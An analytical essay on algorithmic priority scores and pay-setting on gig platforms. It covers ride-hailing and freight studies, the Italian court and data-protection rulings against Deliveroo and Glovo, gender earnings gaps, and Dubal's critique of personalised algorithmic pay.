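Chen and colleagues obtained records of all completed ride-hailing trips in a city of about 11 million people in December 2018. Platform X had over 90% of the market, and drivers rarely switched between apps. The main analysis covers 40,104 Platform X drivers on 21 working days.

The records did not include the scores, so the researchers sorted drivers by their schedules. They use "high-performing" for drivers who worked at least two consecutive hours at the favoured times on at least 8 of the 21 days. Because the label reflects when people worked, not how well, "committed" is a better name for this group and "flexible" for the rest. Committed drivers were 59% of the total and averaged 159 hours in the month, compared with 26 for flexible drivers.

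Committed drivers earned 8% more than flexible drivers who worked in the same hour and districts. They received 7% more orders per hour and waited about two minutes less each hour. Their passengers were also slightly less likely to cancel.

The researchers tested whether committed drivers earned more per hour because they were better at finding work. The gap barely changed when they compared drivers within the same square kilometre and the same quarter of an hour. Committed drivers cancelled fewer rides than flexible drivers, so they were not earning more by rejecting bad ones. They drove 0.5% faster, but this could explain only 0.24 of the 3.85-unit gap in hourly earnings.

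The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than 8%. The study infers working time from trips and counts any hour with at least ten minutes of work as a full hour, so a driver who starts at 8.40 appears to have been idle since 8.00. Flexible drivers work shorter days, so a larger share of their hours is likely to be incomplete. Among drivers who had also worked in the previous hour, the gap was just under 6%.

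A separate estimate suggests the opposite, with a gap of between 5.6 and 9 units an hour. It uses changes in rainfall and air quality in drivers' home towns, which may affect who moves to the city to drive full-time. The estimate is valid only if these conditions affect drivers' hourly earnings solely through their schedules. People who move because of a bad harvest may differ from other drivers in other ways, so the direct comparison seems more reliable.

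The timing of work mattered much more for hourly earnings than the amount. Drivers at the 75th percentile for monthly hours worked 172 hours, compared with 27 at the 25th percentile, but this difference was associated with less than 1% higher hourly earnings. Doing 72% of their work at the favoured times, instead of 55%, was associated with 6.4% higher hourly earnings, even compared with others working in the same hour. In this city, the penalty seems to fall mainly on people who work outside the favoured times, and less on those who work short hours.

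### What would happen without the rule

To estimate the effects of abolishing priority, Chen and colleagues built a model in which drivers first choose whether to commit to a block of at least two hours at a favoured time. They then decide hour by hour whether to work, comparing expected pay with the value of their time elsewhere. The researchers estimate that starting a shift has a fixed cost of 124 units, or about two and a half hours' earnings. Passenger demand falls by about 1.2% when fares rise by 1%.

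The researchers then replaced priority with random assignment among nearby drivers. The table shows the results both when fares stay the same and when the platform sets new ones.

| Change after abolishing priority | Fares unchanged | Platform resets fares |
|---|---|---|
| Average fare | 0 | +7.79% |
| Platform revenue | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Passengers' surplus | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| All drivers' surplus | +0.14% | +0.49% |
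| Drivers who stay committed | −0.63% | −0.16% |
| Drivers who were already flexible | +0.69% | +0.99% |
| Drivers who switch to flexible schedules | +3.51% | +3.81% |
| Share of drivers who are committed, percentage points | −11.48 | −9.98 |

If fares stay the same, too few drivers work at midday and in the late afternoon, and passengers cannot get rides. Higher fares solve most of this problem by attracting drivers and reducing demand. About a tenth of drivers move to flexible schedules, and these drivers gain the most. Their surplus rises by 3.81%, which is more money than 3.81% of their earnings because surplus in the model also includes the value of the time they spend off the app.

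In the model, priority lowers drivers' average hourly pay by about 7%, roughly in line with the lower fares. Committed drivers earn 8% more than flexible drivers under the rule, but not necessarily 8% more than they would without it.

Removing the rule would hurt passengers, the platform and drivers who remain committed. Many committed drivers are migrants; 69% lacked local household registration, compared with 53% of flexible drivers. Chen and colleagues also expect older drivers and women with committed schedules to lose, and young local men to benefit. The overall effect on women is unclear because they more often have flexible schedules.

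These predictions about age and sex are tentative. The model groups drivers by the times of day they prefer, and the researchers then compare those groups with the kinds of people who work at those times. Only 2.7% of the drivers were women. Once the platform resets fares, the group that does worst loses 0.02%, so few drivers would have a strong financial reason to defend the rule.

The economist Nick Buchholz discussed the study at a US Federal Trade Commission conference in November 2024, in slides also titled *Driving the Drivers*. Buchholz (2024) pointed out that, in the model, giving favoured drivers more jobs is equivalent to letting them keep a larger share of each fare. An hour with 8% more work at the usual rate pays the same as an hour with the usual amount of work at an 8% higher rate. This raises the question of why a platform would adjust assignment instead of pay.

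Buchholz suggested three reasons. Assignment reveals less to drivers about what their work is worth. It may also keep them working, because drivers with little idle time have fewer chances to consider going home, and the platform can assign a long trip when a driver might otherwise leave. Finally, it lets the platform match favoured drivers with the best passengers, which fits the slightly lower cancellation rate in the data. Only this matching clearly benefits anyone other than the platform.

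### A freight platform that favours good records

Chen and Sun (2025), in *More Than a Match*, studied a Chinese freight platform that broadcasts each delivery request to nearby drivers. Interested drivers apply, and the platform chooses one. The customer then sees the driver's record and can accept or cancel without penalty. The platform earns no commission on the matches that customers cancel, about 9% of the total, so it has a reason to choose drivers whom customers are likely to accept.

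The platform keeps its rule secret, but the researchers partly reconstructed it. For each of 34,802 requests over two weeks in August 2022, they knew which drivers had applied and which one had got it. They trained a machine-learning model to rank the chosen driver first among the applicants, using details such as ratings, punctuality, refusals and time on the platform. If experienced drivers usually win over less experienced applicants, for example, the model gives experience more weight. The results suggest that the platform favours drivers with higher behaviour scores, longer experience, better ratings and more completed orders.

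The researchers then combined these attributes into a single score, giving more weight to those that had helped most to predict winners, and split the 3,124 drivers into two equal groups.

| | High-score drivers | Low-score drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score | 110.6 | 91.9 |
| Completed orders | 923 | 192 |
| Days on the platform | 688 | 215 |
| Average rating | 4.90 | 4.83 |
| On-time rate | 94% | 87% |
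| Hourly earnings, yuan | 31.31 | 27.26 |

This method approximates the rule. Experience, completed orders and ratings tend to go together, so the model's estimate for one may include the effect of another. Chen and Sun also do not report how often the model correctly predicted which applicant got the job. An outsider could still use the method to check a platform's description of its rule if they had the full list of applicants for each job.

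High-score drivers earned about 15% more per hour than low-score drivers working at the same time. This comparison doesn't account for where drivers worked, what vehicles they had or how often they applied. Dividing each group's total earnings by its total hours gives a gap of only about 7%. The evidence that priority causes the gap is therefore weaker than in the ride-hailing study, where researchers could compare drivers in the same place at the same time.

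In Chen and Sun's model, choosing at random among applicants would reduce the platform's commission revenue by about 3.5%. High-score drivers would lose 2.4% of their surplus and low-score drivers would gain about 2%. Customers would also be worse off because they would more often get a driver they did not want.

Chen and Sun also varied how strongly the platform favours high-score drivers when both groups apply for the same job. Revenue peaked when a high-score driver won 65% of these contests. Below that level, the platform loses money because customers cancel more often. Above it, low-score drivers get so little work that many stop logging in, and too few drivers remain. Gao's dissertation on firms that use both employees and freelancers supports this explanation. It finds that favouring employees makes them more productive but drives freelancers away, so a firm may do better to favour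 freelancers when workers are scarce.

### Does reliability deserve a reward?

People who defend priority scores usually argue that reliable workers deserve a reward, that the score measures reliability, and that the reward is proportionate. This argument from merit succeeds only if all three claims are true.

The strongest of the three claims is that reliability deserves a reward. A driver who turns up late or cancels inconveniences the customer, and may leave other drivers with less work if the customer stops using the app. People generally accept that doing a job well can justify better pay, and a worker who takes extra care could reasonably complain if it made no difference.

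However, Platform X's score mostly rewards people for being available when the platform needs them. A reliable driver who never misses a pick-up but works only from 7 to 9 each morning still gets a low score. Working at night is a burden, so availability can also be a good reason for higher pay. But this is an argument for compensation rather than priority, and it applies equally to everyone who takes on the burden. If two drivers both work from 1 to 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, they help the platform equally in that hour, whatever they did in the previous thirty days.

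A platform could reply that it isn't judging what anyone deserves and only needs an incentive that works. Chen and colleagues' results support this, because the rule lowers fares and increases the number of rides. But these benefits to passengers and the platform have to be weighed against the harm to drivers, and they don't show that drivers with low scores deserve to earn less.

### Does the score measure reliability?

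Illness is a counterexample, because the driver whose score fell from 240 to 160 may have spent those ten days in hospital and will be just as punctual afterwards. The platform could pause the thirty-day window during illness, so that the driver returns with 240 points. It would then have to ask for medical evidence, which raises Anderson's objection to intrusive questions. It would be simpler to let every driver pause the window for a certain number of days a year without giving a reason.

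Care duties have a more varied effect. A parent who drives from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. while the children are at school works only at a favoured time and could do well. A parent who is free only before school and in the late afternoon earns fewer points for the same number of hours. If either stops work for a thirty-day school holiday, their score falls to zero. None of this depends on how well they drive. Since women do more of the care work in most countries, such rules could also affect men's and women's earnings differently. *When Do Amenity Preferences Generate a Gender Wage Gap?* (2026) identifies two ways a gig platform can produce a gender pay gap, through matching and through how it sets pay.

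Newcomers start with no record. On Platform X, a new driver who earns 8 points a day needs thirty days to catch up with an established driver who earns the same. The freight platform also favours long experience, which drivers cannot gain faster by doing good work. On average, high-score drivers there had been on the platform for more than a year longer, but their ratings were only 0.07 higher.

The few measurements that exist for a newcomer are also unreliable. A new driver who delivers 94% of orders on time, the average for high-score freight drivers, still has a 12% chance of being late on at least two of the first ten. That would give the driver an on-time rate of 80% or less, below the 87% average for low-score drivers. A platform that ranks people after ten orders will put some of its best newcomers near the bottom.

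For a single urgent job, a platform can reasonably prefer a driver with a long record of good work over one it knows nothing about, because the record is useful evidence. But if the platform always does this, it can't find out which newcomers are good. Reserving some jobs for new drivers would help both the drivers and the platform.

In the freight study, customers were 4.4 percentage points more likely to accept a high-score driver. But they choose before the delivery, after seeing the driver's rating and number of completed orders, so their choices show that they trust the record, not that it predicts good service. The difference in punctuality is better evidence that scores track quality, although punctuality is itself part of the score. The freight score probably reflects some reliability and a lot of experience, while Platform X's score mainly reflects availability.

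### Is the reward proportionate?

Drivers on Platform X who work six times as many hours earn 8% more per hour, so their total earnings rise faster than their hours. A higher score raises pay for every hour worked, and people with higher scores usually work more hours.

Suppose a part-time driver works 80 hours a month and has 120 points, while a full-time driver works 160 hours and has 240. At 0.0149 units per point, priority is worth about 1.8 units an hour to the part-time driver and 3.6 to the full-time driver. Over the month, the full-time driver gets four times the bonus (572 units rather than 143) for twice the work. This would be proportionate only if the second 80 hours were worth more to the platform than the first. They might be, if committed drivers make supply easier to predict, but the study doesn't measure this.

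On the freight platform, customers accepted high-score drivers 93% of the time and low-score drivers 88% of the time, so assigning an order to a high-score driver produces about 5% more commission on average. This is a rough measure of the benefit to the platform. High-score drivers earn 15% more per hour than low-score drivers, or 7% more using total earnings and hours. By the larger figure, their reward is about three times the benefit. Better service may also bring customers back, which would justify a larger gap, but two weeks of data are too few to show this.

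If a platform always gives a contested job to the driver with the higher score, it will choose a driver with 240 points over one with 239 every time, although their records are practically the same. If it gives the higher scorer a 65% chance instead, it still rewards a good record, and the other driver gets about a third of the jobs they compete for. Chen and Sun's results suggest that this kind of limit on priority can also be good for revenue, so giving every contested job to high-score drivers is hard to defend, even on commercial grounds.

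### When fewer jobs lower the score

Scores can also reinforce themselves, because a worker with a low score gets fewer jobs and so has fewer chances to earn points, complete orders or improve an average rating. Part of the score then reflects the platform's earlier decisions rather than anything the worker did.

The strength of this loop depends on how many more points a worker loses next month for each point lost this month. If that number is $r$ and is below 1, an initial loss of $L$ points eventually leads to a total loss of

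$$L + rL + r^2L + \dots = \frac{L}{1-r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, a loss of 80 points grows to a total of 160 over the following months. If $r$ is 1 or more, the losses never shrink, and one bad month can push a worker towards having no jobs.

The figures for Platform X suggest a weak loop. Committed drivers score about 250 points more than flexible drivers and spend about 5% more of each hour with passengers. Losing 80 points should therefore reduce a driver's time with passengers by about 1.6%. For someone with 240 points, that means about 4 fewer points over the next thirty days, so $r$ is roughly 0.05 and the total loss is about 84 points. This rough calculation assumes that the driver keeps working the same hours. A driver who logs in less because there are fewer jobs would lose more.

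The loop is likely to be stronger where jobs are scarce, because drivers at the bottom of the ranking may get almost nothing when more idle drivers compete for each job. It is also stronger if the score depends on completed jobs or ratings, because a worker without jobs cannot improve either. The freight platform's rule uses such a score, but Chen and Sun's model keeps each driver's score fixed, so it cannot show how far the gap would widen.

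Something similar happens on websites where clients hire freelancers. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes people who stay on these platforms for months while client invitations gradually stop. It cites 2019 research by Alex Wood and colleagues, who found that rating and ranking systems steered work away from lower-rated freelancers and sometimes threatened their livelihoods. A worker can rarely prove that this is happening, because demand may have fallen or clients may prefer someone else. Checking would require dated records of the worker's ranking and of the work available at the time.

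A platform can weaken the loop by giving drivers points for being available when it needs them, whether or not it assigns them a job. A driver who waits from 1 to 2 p.m. without an offer would get the same points as one who is busy for that hour, so drivers would no longer be penalised when the platform sends work to others. The platform would need to withhold points from people who log in and refuse every job.

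### Does publishing the rule make it fair?

Platform X already tells drivers the formula, their score and their rank, which is more than many platforms do. Publishing the rule lets drivers plan their hours and notice mistakes, and those who can choose between midday and late afternoon can act on the information. The same rule would be worse if it were secret, because drivers would still be penalized without knowing how to avoid it.

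Publishing the scoring rule only helps drivers who can change what they do. A driver recovering from an operation gains little from knowing how many points they lose for each missed day. Continuing to drive under a published rule also does not show that a driver has freely accepted it. Platform X had over 90% of the local market, so drivers who disliked the score had few other apps to turn to.

Platform X's drivers also know that a higher score brings higher priority, but the app's explanation doesn't include how much money this is worth. Chen and colleagues needed records of about a million driver-hours to estimate the value of one point. A driver deciding whether to work another midday shift needs a figure such as "80 points are currently worth about 1.2 units an hour". Buchholz's point about opacity applies even to a published score, because positions in a queue are harder for a driver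 to compare than rates of pay.

Publishing the formula can also intensify competition between workers, because a driver's score matters only relative to other drivers' scores. If every driver responds by adding ten midday hours a month, all their scores rise and the ranking stays much the same. Passengers wait less, but each driver has given up ten hours without gaining an advantage over the others.

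Lyft has dealt with this problem more openly in its priority mode, which gives drivers earlier access to ride requests for lower pay per ride. Jalopnik's *Lyft's Priority Mode Trades Pay For More Rides* put the reduction at 10% when the feature was introduced. A driver who normally completes two $10 rides an hour earns $20. At $9 a ride, the driver needs about 2.22 rides an hour, or 11% more work, to earn the same amount. If every driver had priority, none would get extra rides from it, and this driver would earn $18 an hour. Lyft therefore limits how many drivers can use the mode at once.

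Letting drivers accept lower pay per ride in exchange for priority has advantages over a score. The pay cut is clear, and drivers can get priority immediately instead of first working the right hours for thirty days, so illness and short schedules matter less. But drivers without priority still wait longer, and Jalopnik reported that those who did not opt in seemed to get almost no rides. If that is typical, drivers must choose between lower pay per ride and hardly any work, so opting in is less voluntary than it looks.

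Platforms sometimes argue that publishing a rule in detail would let workers game it. Wang notes that EU rules on rankings allow platforms to withhold details for this reason. The argument has some force for ratings, since drivers might press customers for five stars or avoid those who seem hard to please. It has little force for a score based on hours, because drivers who game Platform X's formula do so by working at midday, when the platform wants them to work.

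## Shift booking and discrimination between groups of workers

Platform X's score affects how many rides drivers get once they are online. On platforms where couriers must book their hours, a score can also determine whether they work at all. The best-documented cases come from Italy, where courts and the data protection authority examined the rankings used by Deliveroo and Glovo, a Spanish delivery platform.

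### How Deliveroo ranked its couriers

Every Monday until November 2020, Deliveroo couriers in Italy could book sessions for the following week. The platform opened only as many places as it expected to need in each zone, and it let couriers into the calendar in three groups. A courier who had been in all three groups testified before the Tribunale di Bologna (2020), which ruled on the system.

| Calendar opens on Monday | Couriers admitted | Hours the courier could book |
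|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | The 15% with the best statistics | Up to 40 |
| 3 p.m. | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 5 p.m. | The other 60% | 1 or 2, sometimes none |

If these hours were typical, the top 15 of every 100 couriers would have held more than half of all booked hours. But the figures come from one courier's memory, and 40 hours was the best case. Couriers could also log in without booking if a place was free. The same courier had never found a free place, but Deliveroo's witness thought a few were usually left.

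Deliveroo grouped couriers by two measures, both covering the last 14 days worked. Reliability measured how often a courier missed a booked session, and peak participation measured how often the courier was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. Deliveroo never disclosed the exact calculation, even in court.

A session counted as missed unless the courier logged in from inside the zone within 15 minutes of the start, though someone who logged in after 20 minutes could still deliver. If reliability was the share of booked sessions attended, missing one session in 20 would lower it by five percentage points. The courier who testified had dropped from 86% to 81% after cancelling weekend sessions late, and moved from the 3 p.m. group to the 5 p.m. group. Returning to the 3 p.m. group was probably hard, because couriers in earlier groups could first take the weekend sessions that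 raised peak participation.

### The Bologna ruling

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. The Italian law in the Bologna case covers religion, personal beliefs, disability, age and sexual orientation, and other laws cover sex and ethnic origin. A platform that put every courier over 50 in the 5 p.m. group would discriminate directly.

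Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that is the same for everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not the platform intended it. The rule is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

Statistics can help show a disadvantage. Suppose 800 men and 200 women work for a platform, and the 11 a.m. group contains 135 of the men and 15 of the women. About 17% of the men are in that group, but only 7.5% of the women. Under Italian law, figures like these can create a presumption of discrimination, which the platform then has to disprove.

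The three unions that sued Deliveroo in December 2019 had no such figures and did not name individual victims. The court accepted the case anyway, because the law lets unions act against collective discrimination when they cannot identify the people affected. It also held that the law protects couriers even if they are self-employed, and that taking part in union activity counts as a personal belief.

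The court then considered couriers who went on strike. Missing a booked session to strike lowered a courier's reliability, and therefore the chance of booking hours later. Deliveroo replied that a striking courier could log in and refuse every order, but the courier would still have had to travel to the work zone to log in. Cancelling the session well in advance would have let Deliveroo find a replacement, which would have defeated the purpose of the strike.

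The same reasoning applied to couriers who missed a session because they were ill, disabled or looking after a sick child. Deliveroo said it neither knew nor wanted to know why couriers were absent. The court considered this disregard for reasons the source of the discrimination, because the rule gave the same penalty to someone who missed a session for a trivial reason and someone with a legally protected one.

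Deliveroo could have distinguished between reasons for absence. Its own witness explained that staff already corrected couriers' statistics when an accident prevented them from working consecutive shifts or when the app failed. The court concluded that the company had deliberately chosen to ignore every other reason for absence.

The court also rejected Deliveroo's justification. Deliveroo argued that couriers were self-employed and that penalising missed sessions freed places for others. The court did not object to encouraging early cancellation, but found that Deliveroo had not shown why couriers should be unable to excuse a late cancellation.

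The ruling is most convincing for strikers and disabled couriers. A short illness such as flu isn't a protected characteristic under the law, so including it depends on the court's broader view that a platform should accept legitimate reasons for absence.

Deliveroo had already dropped the system on 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the ruling, so the court could not order it to stop. The court ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in a national newspaper, and to pay the unions €50,000. It awarded nothing to individual couriers for lost hours. A company spokesperson called the system a "historic optional booking model", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*.

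The court classified the discrimination as indirect, but the labour lawyer Maria Teresa Carinci treats it as direct discrimination on trade-union grounds. A business need can justify indirect discrimination but generally not direct discrimination.

### Glovo's excellence score

Glovo's Italian company, Foodinho, gave couriers an "excellence score" that determined who could book shifts first. *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, lists the score's four parts and their weights in Florence.

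| Measure, over the last 28 days of use | Weight |
|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 33% |
| Work in high-demand slots, usually Saturday and Sunday dinner | 17% |
| Booked slots missed | 5% |

Foodinho stretched each measure so that the lowest-scoring courier in the city got 0 and the highest-scoring got 5, which turned small differences between couriers into large ones. For example, if raw ratings ranged from 4 to 5, a courier with 4.2 would get 1 out of 5.

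Suppose one courier gets 5 on everything. Another has equally good ratings and attendance, but gets 2.5 for orders delivered because of shorter hours and 0 for high-demand slots because of family duties. The second courier's score is

$$0.45 \times 2.5 + 0.33 \times 5 + 0.17 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 5 \approx 3.0.$$

In November 2023, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) ruled that three of the four measures discriminated indirectly. Counting deliveries and high-demand hours disadvantaged couriers who could not work as much because of age, disability or family circumstances, and penalising missed slots disadvantaged couriers who went on strike. The court did not rule on customer ratings because the unions had not challenged them.

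Foodinho argued that the score affected only booking, not the number of orders, and that few slots ever filled up. The court replied that choosing hours before others is itself an advantage, and that some slots did fill up. Foodinho gave no business reason for the rule, saying instead that it protected couriers. The court therefore had little to weigh against the disadvantage, so another platform might still justify a similar rule with evidence about its operations.

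The court also found religious discrimination, at least against Jewish couriers who observe the Sabbath. This disadvantage depends on the season because the Sabbath ends at nightfall on Saturday, which is before dinner in winter but can be after 9 p.m. in a Sicilian summer.

The two courts differ somewhat on how to solve the problem of missed shifts. The Bologna court criticised Deliveroo for giving couriers no way to justify an absence. The Palermo court held that letting strikers declare their reason would not be enough, because they may also strike without announcing it. A form for explaining absences might therefore satisfy the Bologna court but not the Palermo court. A platform could instead ignore a set number of missed sessions without asking why, or leave attendance out of the score, though it would then need another way to discourage people from booking places they don't use.

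Foodinho had to end the discrimination, draw up a plan with the unions to remove its effects, and pay the unions €40,000. The court rejected a claim about facial recognition, which allowed couriers 8 failed attempts in Palermo and 18 in L'Aquila. Couriers in different cities do not compete for the same slots, and Foodinho had based the limits on how often it found people illegally passing on their accounts.

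### The data protection authority's decisions

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, examined the same companies under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It asked whether couriers understood and could challenge the automated decisions about them, rather than whether a particular group was at a disadvantage.

Italy's data protection authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in July 2021, in a case covering about 8,000 couriers (Enforcement Tracker lists the breaches). The company had not been transparent enough about how it assigned orders and shifts, and the authority ordered it to check regularly that its algorithms produced accurate results (A&O Shearman, *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies non compliant processing*).

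A month earlier, the authority had fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* describes how automated scoring excluded some couriers from work opportunities. Couriers had no adequate way to contest the result or have a person review it. The authority also ordered Foodinho to prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback and to check for them again whenever it changed how feedback affected the score.

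The fine led to a separate dispute about its size, which did not address whether the scoring had been fair. A Milan court annulled the fine because it came to 7.29% of what the court took to be Foodinho's worldwide turnover, above the GDPR's 4% limit. In September 2023, Italy's highest court overturned that decision and sent the case back to Milan, as Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Supreme Court judges have the authority to review and potentially revise* reports. The percentage limit applies only when it exceeds €20 million, so the €2.6 million fine was well below the legal maximum.

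In November 2024, the authority fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million. It found that the company still lacked the required safeguards for its score, its assignment of orders and some of its account blocks. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes that the authority again demanded measures against discriminatory use of customer feedback.

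Couriers may also struggle to prove how a past score harmed them. In January 2026, Glovo's general manager for Italy told a Milan court that the company had deleted historical data on couriers' shifts, according to LaPresse's *Work Glovo in court rider shift data deleted for privacy* (2026). Four couriers were suing for employment rights and back pay, and the judge had asked for records of shifts and the incentive system. Glovo said it had deleted the data on its privacy officer's instructions, after abolishing the incentive system. Deleting old data can protect couriers' privacy, but it removes the evidence needed to compare groups of couriers.

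### Peak hours, customer ratings and refused jobs

Rewarding peak-hour availability is likely to disadvantage people who care for children in the evening, as well as some religious and disabled couriers. Platforms have a legitimate aim in having enough couriers when customers order dinner, but it is less clear whether they need to use booking priority to achieve it. Under Glovo's rule, a courier who could not work on Saturday evening also had less choice of hours on Tuesday.

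Higher pay for Saturday evening would attract couriers without affecting who can work on Tuesday. But the study of Platform X showed that priority can cost less than higher pay and keep prices lower for customers. A platform could therefore argue that priority is necessary, but it should have to show how much a bonus would cost and that the bonus would not attract enough couriers. Without this evidence, the priority rule probably fails the test.

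Customer ratings put a group of workers at a disadvantage if customers rate that group lower for the same work. Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, found this pattern on a North American home-repair platform. Under a five-star system, non-white workers received lower ratings and earned about 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. When the platform switched to thumbs up or thumbs down, the racial gap disappeared.

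Glovo already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have reduced this risk. But its score exaggerated small differences between couriers. Couriers also could not see which customer or order a bad rating came from, so they could only make a general complaint.

Good service is a legitimate aim, and customers know whether their food arrived cold. A platform could pursue that aim with less risk of bias by counting only specific complaints that it has checked. To test for bias, it would have to compare ratings between groups, which is difficult if it does not record ethnicity. An independent researcher could survey a sample of couriers and match their answers to their ratings without sharing individual answers with the platform.

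Judging couriers by their acceptance rate may disadvantage disabled couriers who refuse heavy orders or buildings with many stairs, and women who refuse places that feel unsafe at night. Whether it does depends on who refuses which jobs. Platforms have a legitimate interest in avoiding delays, but one refusal usually delays an order by only a few seconds. Counting every refusal equally is therefore hard to defend when the platform could ignore refusals for safety or accessibility, or offer the job to the next courier.

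Italian law also prohibits platforms from reducing anyone's work because they refuse jobs, whatever group they belong to. Foodinho told the data protection authority, Garante Privacy, that refusals did not affect access to work. But according to its training slides, couriers who refused every order in a slot lost their guaranteed place in that slot, and the company was entitled to remove the guarantee from adjacent slots after a single refusal. Its records also listed refused or cancelled orders as a reason for excluding couriers from the platform. In its 2024 decision, Garante Privacy held that the excellence score also broke this rule, because couriers who accept fewer jobs deliver fewer orders.

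The same objection could apply to systems that make fewer offers to workers whom they predict will refuse.

### The gender gap at Uber

Groups can also earn different amounts when a platform does not rank workers. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), including economists who had worked at Uber, studied more than a million of its US drivers in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*. Men earned about 7% more per hour than women, even though Uber then paid by time and distance, using a formula that did not include gender.

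Cook and colleagues attribute the whole gap to three causes. Experienced drivers earn more per hour, and men had more experience on the platform because they drove more each week and were less likely to quit. Men also worked in more profitable places, mainly because of where drivers lived and, to a lesser extent, safety. Men drove slightly faster too, which explained about half of the gap.

Driving faster can raise hourly pay because a driver who finishes a trip sooner can start another. If the pay is $1 per mile and $0.20 per minute, an hour of driving passengers at 25 miles an hour pays $25 + $12 = $37, while an hour at 26 miles an hour pays $38.

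The study found no evidence that customer discrimination contributed to the gap, unlike on the home-repair platform. Its data are from 2015 to 2017, before Uber began setting pay separately for each trip, so the gap may be different now. The drivers in the study could log in whenever they wanted. Under a system like Glovo's, women who delivered fewer orders would also have had less choice of hours, which could widen the gap.

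*The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labor Market* (Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues, 2023) found a larger gap in online piecework. Women on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, earned about 20% less per hour than men. Women and men did similar tasks and had similar experience, but women interrupted their work more often, which slowed them down. The gap was concentrated among workers with children. It may be a different size for couriers, who cannot interrupt a delivery in the same way, but the study shows how care duties can lower hourly pay even when the rate per task is the same.

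A rule can also favour a group that is often disadvantaged elsewhere. Platform X's score was more likely to benefit migrants, who more often had committed schedules, than women, who more often had flexible ones. Removing the score could help women but harm migrants.

There is much less evidence on disability. Neither Italian ruling contains figures on disabled couriers' hours or earnings, and a platform that does not record disability cannot calculate them. This makes the rules themselves more important, because a courier who cannot work long shifts may have stopped logging in before anyone measures a gap in hours or earnings.

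### Is a gap that comes from choices unfair?

One view is that the gap in average pay between male and female Uber drivers is not unfair. Uber offered men and women the same pay formula, and drivers decided where, when and how fast to drive. Someone who completes more trips serves more passengers, and equalising average pay would mean paying some people more for less work. Women may also value a short drive home or a quiet area more than the money they give up. On Dworkin's view, such differences can be fair if people started with a fair share of resources.

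The other answer is that many of these choices have little to do with preference. A woman who avoids a profitable area at night because she fears assault has not chosen lower pay in the same sense as someone who prefers quiet streets. A parent who stops driving when the school day ends gains less experience and so earns less. Anderson's objection applies to treating that lower income as simply a choice. Pay also depends on the platform, which chooses whether to reward speed, long experience or work on weekend evenings.

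Both answers are plausible, and which is more convincing depends on what causes the gap. Higher earnings from experience seem fair if experienced drivers have learned to find passengers more quickly, but less so if the platform gives them priority only because they have worked there longer. A gap caused by fear is unfair even if the pay formula is neutral, and a platform can reduce it by improving safety or letting drivers refuse dangerous trips without a penalty.

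Passengers benefit from a quick trip, but other people on the road bear some of the risk, and drivers who keep to the speed limit should not earn less than those who break it. Paying more per minute and less per mile would reduce the reward for driving fast. In the example above, paying $0.50 per mile and $0.41 per minute would keep pay at about $37 an hour at 25 miles an hour, but halve the gain from driving one mile an hour faster.

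## Pay set trip by trip and the loss of predictability

Most of the examples so far use a published formula, such as $1 per mile and $0.20 per minute, which pays everyone the same for the same trip. In many places, Uber has replaced such formulas with dynamic pricing, in which software sets the fare and the driver's pay trip by trip. In the UK, Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. Since early 2023, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay there have varied independently.

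### When every offer has its own price

When a platform prices each offer individually instead of using a fixed formula, the fairness of its pay can't be judged separately from the fairness of how it shares out jobs. Suppose two drivers each get ten offers in an evening for similar trips, and neither will drive for less than £8. The first is offered £10 every time, accepts all ten and earns £100. The second is offered £10 for five trips and £6 for the other five, refuses the £6 offers and earns £50. The drivers would look equally treated in records of offers and in records of pay per trip, because both got ten offers and earned £10 for each trip they completed.

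An offer at a price the driver is sure to refuse has much the same effect as no offer. A platform can also favour a driver without changing any prices, by assigning that driver longer trips or, as Platform X does, more trips.

The methods for evening out earnings have the same problem. FairFoody balances couriers' paid minutes, which evens out their incomes only if every courier earns the same per minute.

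### Dubal's argument against personalised pay

*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), by the law professor Veena Dubal, is the best-known argument against these systems. Dubal defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data about factors such as location, behaviour, supply and demand. The definition includes decisions about who gets which job, because these also determine hourly pay. The term comes from price discrimination, which means charging each customer as much as that customer will pay. Pay doesn't have to differ by sex or ethnicity to meet the definition, though Dubal notes that most of the affected workers in the United States are immigrants or members of racial minorities.

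Dubal spent more than eight years, from 2014, among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising in the San Francisco Bay Area. Drivers reported seeing different surge payments (extra pay for busy times and places) in the same area at the same moment. Some got "quests", bonuses of perhaps $50 to $200 for completing 100 rides in a week, while others got smaller ones or none. One driver who needed one more ride to earn a $100 bonus waited 45 minutes for it in a busy area. The driver suspected that the app was sending rides to people further from their bonuses, but could not check.

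Dubal's next premise is that the platform has far more information than the worker. It can see which offers each person has taken and calculate what it must pay to get the behaviour it wants, while workers can only guess at the formula. Pay can then fall towards the least each person will accept.

Dubal argues that this conflicts with the norms of minimum hourly pay and equal pay for equal work, which underlie American wage law. Drivers also expected to know roughly what a day's work would pay, but many compared the job to gambling. An occasional very good fare kept them working through long periods of poor ones. Because some drivers earned more than others for no visible reason, lower earners often blamed themselves, which made it harder to organise.

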